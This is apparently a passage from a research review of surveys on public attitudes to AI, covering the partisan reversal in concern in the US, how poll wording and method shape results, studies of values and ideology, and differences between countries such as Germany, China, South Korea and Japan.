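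Whether the parties already disagreed about a subject before AI may predict the partisan gap better than whether a question is about a danger or a policy. They had long disagreed about inequality, regulation and the environment, but had no established positions on rogue software. The widest gap in the October ABC poll was over a danger, with 66% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports an AP poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, yet about 60% of people in each party supported limits on new data centres.

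### Competition with China

Rivalry with China is also an older issue than AI, and Republicans worry about it more than Democrats do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Some of that gap probably has little to do with AI, since Pew's *Views of China as a competitor and threat to the U.S.* (2025) found a year earlier that 45% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats called China an enemy.

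Americans favor safety over speed by wide margins when pollsters make them choose. Eight in ten voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. In September 2026, 73% of adults put safe development before staying ahead of the world and 23% chose the reverse, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* reports that in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if those rules somewhat reduced competitiveness.

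Yet the same Change Research survey found that majorities in both parties want to keep America's lead and slow China down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans want their country to develop AI faster than China but also want to slow development down. These wishes conflict only if China would not slow down too, so respondents can endorse both when a poll leaves that open. Sanders and Bannon, who want opposite policies towards China, could each cite such results.

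Small changes in wording also affect the results. In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 43% said negative and 5% positive. In April, Fox News asked about American competitiveness with other countries, and 38% thought AI helped while 32% thought it hurt. A negative effect on "competition" could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, and many respondents may have meant the second.

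The table below lists the main results from 2026, ordered by the size of the partisan gap. The Politico rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters, and the other rows compare Democrats with Republicans.

| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap | Poll and date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 0 | Politico, 13–15 September (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults |
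| AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | +5 | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adults |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 75 | 68 | +7 | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70 | 60 | +10 | Politico, 13–15 September (Landymore) | 2,064 adults |
| Development should pause | 58 | 44 | +14 | Politico, 13–15 September (Landymore) | 2,064 adults |
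| Opposes new data centres nearby | 69 | 54 | +15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults |
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 | +16 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | Adults |
| Supports stricter regulation | 80 | 61 | +19 | Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October (CNA) | Registered voters |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | +22 | AP-NORC, 24–28 September (Pointer) | Adults |
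| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | +22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66 | 36 | +30 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | Adults |
| Very important that the US leads in AI | 34 | 54 | −20 | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults |

### Following the same people

Opposition to local data centres is the clearest example of opinion shifting in both parties while the gap between them stayed about the same. Annenberg interviewed people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 57 to 69% among Democrats and from 39 to 54% among Republicans. Each round included about 500 Republicans and 650 Democrats, so each party's figure has a margin of error of five or six points. The narrowing of the gap from 18 points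 to 15 could easily be sampling error, but the rise in opposition is much too large for that.

Most polls question new people each time, so an apparent change in opinion can come from who happens to answer. Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 people, 93% of the first group, and could compare each person's two answers. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among these people (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), compared with 11.8 points (6.9 to 16.6) between the two full samples. The shift therefore reflects people changing their answers. The first estimate is more precise because lasting differences between people cancel out. Annenberg reports these individual changes only for everyone together, so they do not show how much each party's members moved.

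When the same people were interviewed again after four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country had barely changed, from 42 to 40%. But many people evidently gave a different answer, some because they had changed their minds and some perhaps because they had never had a firm view. The correlation between people's answers in the two rounds was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. It was 0.55 for data centres, and only 0.66 even for how often people used AI.

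### Party compared with age, gender and education

Other divisions are often larger than the one between parties. The Annenberg survey allows a fair comparison because the same people answered every question at the same time. The figures are percentages from June and July 2026. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Non-users | Heavy users |
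|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the US negatively | 41 | 36 | 47 | 30 | 54 | 29 |
| AI will affect jobs negatively | 66 | 50 | 69 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| AI will affect the environment negatively | 58 | 37 | 67 | 35 | 54 | 46 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 69 | 54 | 70 | 57 | 64 | 60 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 63 |

Views of AI's overall effect on the country differed by 5 points between the parties, 17 points between the youngest and oldest adults, and 25 points between non-users and heavy users. Using AI may make people more favourable to it, or people who dislike it may avoid using it. Party mattered most for regulation, where age made little difference. The survey included only 213 people under 30, so their figures could be off by nearly nine points in either direction.

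Young adults have not always been the most pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2026, the first time a majority had been. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll from the year before, which asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress was slower. Baby boomers were the most cautious generation, with 91% agreeing, compared with 74% of Generation Z. Older people may like caution in general, while younger people may worry because they expect to live with the consequences.

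Young voters lean Democratic, so age could explain some of the rise in Democrats' concern, but it is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. If people under 30 made up a fifth of Democrats, a 20-point rise in concern among them would raise the party's average by only 4 points. It also would not explain why Republicans became less worried.

Differences by gender and education are often about as large as the party gap. In the June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of men and 36% of women said it was very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, as did 50% of people with a bachelor's degree and 39% of those without one. The age gap on that question was wider than the party gap, at 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30. In a November 2025 Fox News survey, graduates were also 10 to 15 points more likely than non-graduates to call AI a good thing, depending on whether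 the question was about society, mental health, daily life or work. Graduates may have better reason to expect a benefit from AI.

### What can go wrong with these numbers

Polls taken between May and October 2026 put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI at anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk. Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% thought AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future, and Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably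 be concerned and say that it could happen, but would not call it likely. For the same reason, a difference between two of these polls is poor evidence of a trend.

Sponsors choose the wording of survey questions, and some want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of adults in its survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Politico's later poll offered the benefits of AI as a reason to continue, and 48% supported a pause. Events over the following year should, if anything, have increased support, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. Gizmodo describes a more obviously loaded question, which set help for workers who lose their jobs to AI against incentives that would let technology companies "profit while eliminating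 jobs in the US". Given that choice, 67% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters supported help for workers, but this is weak evidence of how either group would weigh jobs against innovation in a neutral question.

Even pollsters without an obvious stake find different levels of favourable opinion of AI. In April 2026, 43% of registered voters told Fox News that they had a favourable opinion of it. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56% told the polling company HarrisX the same in July. Opinion is unlikely to have improved by 13 points in three months, since other polls found no similar rise. Trends are most reliable when one pollster repeats the same question, which is why the Pew series is so important.

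Many Americans call themselves independent but usually vote for one party, and pollsters also differ on whether to count these "leaners" as Democrats or Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), an earlier release of the spring results, counted 115 independents where the later release counted 162. The reclassification changed the figures on data centres by no more than a point in either party, though independents' opposition fell from 54 to 51%. Grouping people by their last vote, as Politico did, avoids the problem but leaves out everyone who did not vote for Trump or Harris. In that poll 22% of all adults had no opinion on a pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters, so the people left out must have been much more likely to have no opinion.

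Party switching could also have reversed the gap without anyone changing their mind about AI, if Republicans who feared AI had become Democrats. Of every 100 Republicans in 2023, 59 were mainly concerned about AI. For switching alone to lower that number to 49, at least 10 of those 59 would have had to leave the party and be replaced by people who were not mainly concerned. An exchange sorted so closely by views on AI is hard to believe when so few people vote on the issue, although some switching may have contributed.

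Few voters seem to feel strongly about AI. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. These voters may be fatalistic, or they may have given the pollster an alarming answer without quite believing it.

### Worldviews or party leaders

The reversal fits the theory of elite cues better than a theory of stable worldviews, under which Republicans should still have been the more worried party in 2026. Cultural cognition does not clearly predict their earlier worry either, because it holds that individualists tend to dismiss warnings about an industry. A defender could answer that many Republicans are hierarchists who saw AI as a threat to the social order, but would then have to explain why they stopped seeing it that way.

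The timing also suggests that political leaders influenced opinion. Half of the 20-point swing in the Pew series came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump won the election, returned to office and made American dominance in AI a goal. But the gap had already begun to narrow before then, so Trump cannot have caused all of the swing. After June 2025, most of the movement was among Democrats, whose leaders were not offering them a shared position on AI. Those Democrats may have been reacting against Trump and the executives around him.

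Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed their views the most, as Zaller's model would predict if they follow politics more closely than moderates do. But ideology is only a rough measure of attention to politics, and it overlaps with worldview, so Kahan could say that AI's meaning to each group changed and the people with the strongest worldviews noticed first. The change took two or three years, which is slow for a response to a cue but fast for a shift in cultural meaning. None of these polls reports results by worldview, so they cannot show whether people with different worldviews still disagree within each party.

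Some of the reversal may have been a sensible response to a change of government. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials to regulate AI had reason to be less confident once Trump's officials took over, and a Republican had reason to be more confident. This explains the change in confidence in regulators well, but it explains the change in answers about jobs less well, unless people thought the president would affect how many jobs AI replaces.

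Republicans have not fully adopted Trump's position on AI. A third of them told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Opinion on data centres fits the theory of elite cues least well. Trump repeatedly championed their construction, yet Republican opposition to having one nearby rose by 15 points in four months. Noise and electricity bills affect people directly, which may limit a party leader's influence.

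## Studies that measure values and worldviews

A few academic studies asked people how equal or individualist they want society to be, or measured ideology with more than a party label. None of the polls that recorded the parties' reversal asked about equality or individualism. Most of the studies collected their data before 2025, while Republicans were still the more worried party, so their findings about conservatives may no longer hold. Their findings about how values relate to opinions on AI may have held up better.

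### Using AI and regulating it

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys from spring 2021, one of 3,524 US adults and one of 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in computing. Both surveys measured four values with four statements each. The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. The other two values were general aversion to risk and distrust of technology, the latter measured with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". The questions about AI came afterwards so they would not influence the answers about values. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

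The analysis used structural equation modelling. The researcher draws a diagram of arrows showing what is supposed to influence what, and software estimates the arrow strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. In an invented example, one extra unit of individualism raises the benefit people expect from AI by 0.2, and one extra unit of expected benefit raises support for using AI by 0.5. One extra unit of individualism then raises support by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 through expected benefit, on top of any direct effect. In the study's diagram, values and demographic traits influence expected benefit, and all three influence support.

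Individualists were more in favour of using AI, and people who distrusted technology were less so. Egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more in favour, which was surprising because both groups usually view new technologies less favourably. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to temper unfair hierarchies. The results may also reflect the study's timing, before ChatGPT existed and when few members of the public had strong opinions about AI.

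To see how much values mattered, the researchers refitted the model without the effects of values on opinions about AI. The table shows the percentage of variance each version explained among the public.

| Opinion about AI | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27.4 | 13.4 |
| It will benefit society | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| It should be used | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| It should be carefully managed | 23.5 | 9.0 |
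| The government should regulate it | 20.1 | 8.4 |

Including people's values in the model more than doubled the variance it explained in support for regulation. Values added almost nothing to what it explained about support for using AI, because people who expected a benefit wanted AI used whatever their values. The model fitted the answers on use less well, so its figures for use are less reliable. Expected benefit mattered little for regulation, and removing its paths from the model lowered the explained variance only from 20.1% to 19.0%. Support for regulation depended more on political orientation and individualism. Learning that AI is useful might therefore make someone keener to use it without making them want fewer rules.

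These effects look larger than the few percent that Sjöberg found, but they can't all be credited to cultural theory. Only individualism and egalitarianism come from that theory, and the table does not separate them from the other two values. One of the statements about technology was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and people who agreed with that would be expected to be wary of AI too.

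The students were less individualist, more egalitarian and less wary of technology than the public. Their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale, but the two groups had almost identical views on government regulation. Self-interest, which might lead people who work in computing to believe that profitable technology does good, cannot fully explain the students' views. They rated the social benefits of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher than the public did, but rated recommendation systems, which are also very profitable, slightly lower.

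### Whether conservatives distrust AI

In the same survey, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI but wanted less government regulation of it. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, examined conservatives' hesitancy in five online studies. They proposed that conservatives are more sensitive to threats, and therefore see more risk in AI and trust it less.

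In the first study, 400 people rated how risky AI seemed and how comfortable they would be relying on it. People one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable with driverless cars and 0.13 less comfortable with medical diagnosis by AI. Once the analysis controlled for perceived risk, the link between conservatism and comfort was close to zero, as one would expect if conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see it as riskier. However, conservatism alone explained only 1 to 4% of the variance in comfort.

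The pattern depended on what the AI was for. In the third study, 502 people each considered either a driverless car or a music recommender, assigned at random. Conservatives saw more risk in the car (a standardised effect of 0.27) but not in the recommender (0.04). A study of 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to evaluating jokes, also found that conservatism was linked to lower trust only when the stakes were high. But the effect was tiny (0.04 standard deviations), and the analysis seems to have treated each person's 27 answers as nearly independent, which makes a chance result more likely to look like a real effect.

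Castelo and Ward then tried to win conservatives over by moral reframing, or arguing for something in terms of the other side's moral concerns. They gave 400 people one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One appealed to fairness, saying that AI would give more people access to good care, and the other to purity, saying that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. Conservatism predicted lower support only among those who read about fairness, because the purity argument lowered liberals' support while barely changing conservatives'. Liberals' support averaged 7.07 with the purity argument and 7.90 with the fairness argument. Few conservatives had taken part, so a final study recruited 200 of them and added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Their support averaged 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one.

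Later research seems to contradict the idea that conservatives are averse to AI. *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes six studies by Iman Paul and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI recommendations for films, music and recipes if they believed the suggestions followed their own past choices. Preference for consistency and resistance to change statistically accounted for the difference. The difference disappeared when the suggestions departed from a person's habits or came from an unfamiliar service. The team also advertised an AI-made playlist on Facebook and got more clicks in conservative regions, though regional figures do not show whether the people who clicked were conservative.

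The choice of task probably explains most of the disagreement. Castelo and Ward had also found no aversion to AI music recommendations. Resistance to change could explain both results, since a driverless car replaces something familiar and a playlist of old favourites preserves it. High stakes alone do not make conservatives wary. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, conservatives were more supportive than others of AI for predicting crime and for autonomous weapons, where mistakes can be deadly. They may have approved of how the police and the army would use it.

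The studies also differ in how they measure trust and ideology. Accepting a recommendation is weak evidence of trust in AI, because a person can take a film tip from a system they would not trust with anything important. "Conservative" is also ambiguous. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists favoured the use of AI while people who called themselves conservative were hesitant, although both traits are associated with the American right. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong if one measured ideology by attitudes to government and the other by attitudes to tradition. This is less of a problem for Castelo and Ward, who got similar results with social and fiscal conservatism.

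The date explains only part of the disagreement, because Paul's team published in May 2025 and must have done much of their work while Republicans were still the more worried party in Pew's surveys. The date matters a lot, though, when applying the 2021 findings today. Castelo and Ward acknowledged that conservatives might have disliked the companies behind AI, such as Google and Facebook, more than AI itself. If so, their aversion should have faded as technology executives moved closer to Trump. If the cause was instead a lasting sensitivity to threat, conservatives should have stayed more worried than liberals. Polls since 2025 fit the explanation about companies better.

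### Studies that find little effect of ideology

Outside the United States, whether people are on the left or right often predicts little about their views on AI. Wen and Chen's *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology* reports a February 2020 survey of 502 people in Taiwan, which measured ideology by opinions on eight referendum subjects, including same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the country's name. Liberals and conservatives expected similar benefits from AI, though liberals saw less risk. Following science news and knowing facts about AI were better predictors than ideology. Nearly four-fifths of the sample had a degree, so the results are weak evidence about less educated Taiwanese. Wen and Chen expected ideology to matter more as AI took on more important tasks, and they cite an American study in which conservatives wanted strict rules for driverless cars.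 O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, however, found that conservatives wanted less regulation of AI in general, and the contrast is another sign that views depend on the application.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which the probability of each answer depends only on the answers that point to it. Software found most of the arrows. Voting intention explained practically none of the variance in fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Expectations about daily life mattered far more. Of those who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 64% strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed.

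Voting intention did matter for views on regulation, but less than the study's figure of 13.4% of the variance suggests. Support for legal requirements was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else. Whatever the sizes of the three groups, differences that small can account for at most about 3% of the variance in people's yes-or-no answers, so the 13.4% seems to describe variation in the model's predictions instead. Fear of uncontrollable AI barely predicted support for having rules at all, because nearly everyone wanted some, but it did predict whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too weak.

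In the largest and most recent of these studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. The table shows how much higher or lower support for regulation was in each group than in its comparison group, with the other characteristics held constant.

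| Group | Compared with | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a high risk | Sees it as a low risk | +0.63 |
| Knows more about AI | Knows less | +0.26 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| Left | Centre | +0.09 |
| Right | Centre | −0.04 |

Neither ideological difference was distinguishable from zero. But Lundgren and Tallberg held perceived risk constant, which would hide any effect ideology has through perceived risk. Their analysis would therefore show almost no difference between left and right even if Castelo and Ward's account were right. An experiment in the same survey avoids this problem. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, and putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. People on the left and right made similar choices, while those who saw AI as risky favoured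 safety more strongly.

Pooling data from several countries could also hide a division within one of them. Americans were only a seventh of the sample, and the three ideology questions covered income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which may not divide people in China as they do in the United States. *Conditional Values* (2026) similarly argues that the values that characterise a society are not necessarily the ones that separate supporters of AI from critics within it. For instance, in a town where everyone is devout, being devout cannot explain why some residents like AI and others do not.

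Ideology seems to matter more when the question concerns a contested social goal. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans which aims should guide adjustments to AI output. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries. Ideology had more influence in the United States than in Germany on whether respondents thought AI should portray the world as it ought to be, a question close to older American arguments about diversity and free speech.

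### Why these studies cannot show what causes what

Studies that measure values have the same limits as studies of party or religion. Those that also measure perceived risk raise a further question, which is whether the perceived risk causes people's discomfort or follows from it. Conservatism may lead people to see driverless cars as dangerous and so feel uncomfortable with them. Or people may dislike the cars for some other reason, such as distrust of the manufacturer, and call them risky to justify the dislike. Castelo and Ward controlled for age, gender, income and education but not for where people lived, which could affect both their politics and their confidence that a driverless car would cope with local roads.

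More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem of causal direction. A structural equation model estimates the strength of an effect after the researcher has decided which way it runs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a different causal diagram can fit the same data equally well, and they defend theirs mainly on theoretical grounds. Cremaschi and colleagues used software to search for links between variables but did not allow any from opinions about AI to voting intention, so their analysis could not have detected any effect of worries about AI on how people vote.

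Perceived risk is especially hard to interpret as an explanation for comfort because the two are so similar. In Castelo and Ward's first study, the standardised effect of perceived risk on comfort was −0.76 for driverless cars. Someone who calls a driverless car dangerous and says they would be uncomfortable in it may be expressing the same feeling in both answers. Randomly giving some people evidence that the cars are safe would test whether perceived risk affects comfort, but it would not show why conservatives saw more risk to begin with.

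In 2021 it was reasonable to assume that people's values shaped their views on AI, rather than the reverse, because, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argued, AI was not prominent enough in public debate to change anyone's basic outlook. That assumption is weaker in 2026, when a voter who has lost work to AI, or lives beside a new data centre, might come to want more government intervention in general.

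## Comparisons between countries and religions

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, and South Koreans are among the least. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question about their concern and excitement over AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults, mostly by phone or face to face. It did not survey China. The table gives percentages for some of the countries.

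| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
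| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

In South Korea, 77% of people are at least as concerned as excited about AI, compared with 88% in the United States. South Koreans look much less relaxed by this measure, which puts the gap between the two countries at 11 points instead of 34. India's figure is low partly because a quarter of Indians gave no answer.

Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. Pew Research Center found that 59% of people aged 50 and over in Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. Young Greeks' level of concern was closer to that of South Koreans than to that of older Greeks.

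The widest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it online between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the consultancy KPMG. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to between 25 and 28% in Finland and Japan. Only 43% of respondents in China were worried about AI, compared with 70% in Japan, and more than 80% in China were optimistic.

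Japan's figures in the two surveys seem to conflict because the surveys asked different questions. Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who was at least moderately worried, while Pew asked whether concern outweighed excitement. Many Japanese people evidently feel some concern and some excitement.

### How Germans and Chinese weigh risks against benefits

People in two countries could disagree about AI because one group sees more danger in it, or because one group cares more about danger. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two explanations in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. They asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from diagnosing patients to escaping human control. Each person rated a random 15 of these, on scales from −100 to +100, for how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how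 useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall.

The researchers then averaged the ratings of each scenario within each country and fitted an equation to the 71 averages:

overall value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Average risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Average benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
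| Average overall value | −11.9 | 19.7 |
| Risk weight | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Benefit weight | +0.715 | +0.484 |
| Constant | −10.3 | +10.3 |
| Variance explained | 84% | 63% |

The Germans saw more risk and less benefit than the Chinese, but they did not give risk more weight. A scenario rated 50 points riskier would lose about 17 points of overall value in Germany and 23 in China, while one rated 50 points more beneficial would gain about 36 points in Germany and 24 in China. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the Chinese weighed risks and benefits more evenly, while the Germans put more emphasis on benefits.

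Judging by the standard errors, the difference between the two groups' risk weights could easily be due to chance, and the difference between their benefit weights is of borderline significance. The constants differ much more clearly. If both groups rated a scenario as neutral on risk and benefit, the Chinese participants would still value it about 21 points more highly. That is roughly two-thirds of the whole gap in average value, so most of the disagreement comes from something the researchers did not measure. They suggest trust in the Chinese government as an explanation, but did not test it.

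The samples were also small and unusual. The researchers recruited through personal networks, most participants were highly educated, and only about a dozen people in each country rated any one scenario. Even so, the two groups differed widely on loss of control. The Germans gave a future in which humans can no longer control AI a risk of +70, while the Chinese gave it +7 and thought it less likely. Yet on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, the same two groups had nearly identical average positive scores, at 4.32 and 4.34.

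The German half of the result has better support. In *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Dolan (2025) describes the same team's survey of 1,100 Germans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. Expected benefit was again a stronger predictor than risk. Brauner told Dolan that the comparison with China was exploratory and could not control for how much people used technology.

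### Democracy and trust in AI

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) asked whether political systems might explain part of this gap. They compared the survey's 47 national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on factors such as elections and civil liberties.

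People in more democratic countries were less favourable to AI. Each extra point on the democracy index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI, 0.173 less belief that it is trustworthy and 0.179 less willingness to trust it, on scales with a maximum of 5 or 7. After controls for income, age, gender, education and knowledge of AI, these differences fell to 0.046, 0.068 and 0.044, and the result for willingness to trust was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar with democracy scores from 2017, so it is unlikely to be the result of AI having already weakened democracy.

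Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions from their government may demand fewer explanations from a machine. They did not test this, and they warn that their results are correlations. The effect of democracy is also hard to separate from that of wealth. Controlling for democracy reduced the emerging economies' advantage by 35% for acceptance and 45% for trust, and controlling for emerging status nearly halved the estimated effect of democracy on acceptance. Their fullest analysis has eleven predictors and only 47 countries, too few to estimate each predictor's effect with much confidence.

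They also checked whether cultural individualism explains the pattern. In the 42 countries with data, individualist societies were less favourable to AI, but this association mostly disappeared once the other controls were included. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found that individualist Americans were more in favour of using AI. The two results are compatible because one compares countries and the other compares people within one country.

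### Why countries differ

Economic hope may explain some of the enthusiasm. In a 30-country survey, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies. But people who like AI for other reasons may also expect it to bring growth. Income alone does not explain the differences between countries in Pew's survey, where Brazilians were far more worried than Germans, Japanese or South Koreans, who are all much richer.

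Trust in government may also explain some of the same cases. In India, 89% of people trusted their country to regulate AI and few were mainly concerned about it, while in Greece 22% trusted theirs and nearly half were mainly concerned. Trust might also help explain the link between weaker democracy and enthusiasm for AI. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries in which people in flawed democracies trusted their governments more than people in full democracies did and had a more positive attitude to AI. Again, the causation could run either way, since people who like AI have less to fear from a regulator's mistakes and so may be more willing to trust one.

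Jasanoff and Kim's theory of national imaginaries would predict South Korea's low concern about AI, since its leaders long presented technology as a means of national development. The theory fits the United States in 2026 less well, because the government promotes AI as a source of national strength but about half the public is still mainly concerned. A defender could say that Americans still hold an older picture of the state, in which it keeps dangerous technologies contained, despite the change of policy.

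Opinion has also changed too fast for a fixed national culture to explain the change. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024. The share of people who were worried rose from 49 to 62% overall and from 49 to 75% in Brazil. In France excitement fell from 58 to 35%, while in South Korea it rose from 57 to 75%. Culture might help to explain why South Koreans reacted so differently, but some event must have prompted these changes, and ChatGPT's arrival is the obvious candidate.

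Few of these explanations easily account for the difference between Norway and Finland. Both are rich Nordic democracies with a Lutheran heritage. Yet more than half of people in Norway were willing to trust AI, which put it among the advanced economies with the most trust, while Finland was one of the two with the least.

### What the surveys may get wrong

Online surveys probably exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, only 46% of Indians had heard or read anything about AI. Online panels leave out people who are offline, and they are probably less likely to have heard of it. In many countries, people who use the internet most are also less worried. In Greece, 20% of those online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Gillespie and colleagues tried to match their samples to each population, but they acknowledge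 that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and that respondents in three were more urban than the population. Online sampling cannot explain the result in South Korea, where Pew's phone survey and the online one both found a favourable public.

People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any survey statement, or to choose the middle of a scale. People in China may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes. If such reluctance fully explained the link between democracy and attitudes to AI, the link should weaken when the most authoritarian countries are excluded. But when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the link became somewhat stronger.

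*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a study of traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States, gives another reason to doubt that caution explains everything. Participants in the three regions were equally accepting of conventional surveillance, but Chinese participants were more accepting of surveillance that used AI and saw less risk in it. People afraid to criticise the state would presumably be afraid to criticise its ordinary cameras too, though they might be especially reluctant to criticise AI, which the comparison does not rule out.

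Researchers know much more about some places than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviewed 29 studies of what people think of AI in general, and the largest number covered the United States, Europe and Australia.

### Japan and its robots

According to a popular story, the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them. The usual explanation is religious. In Shinto and some Buddhist traditions, a spirit can inhabit an object, so a machine with a mind is not especially disturbing. In Christianity and Judaism, only God creates souls, and anyone who tries to make a mind usurps God's place, as in the tales of Frankenstein and the golem.

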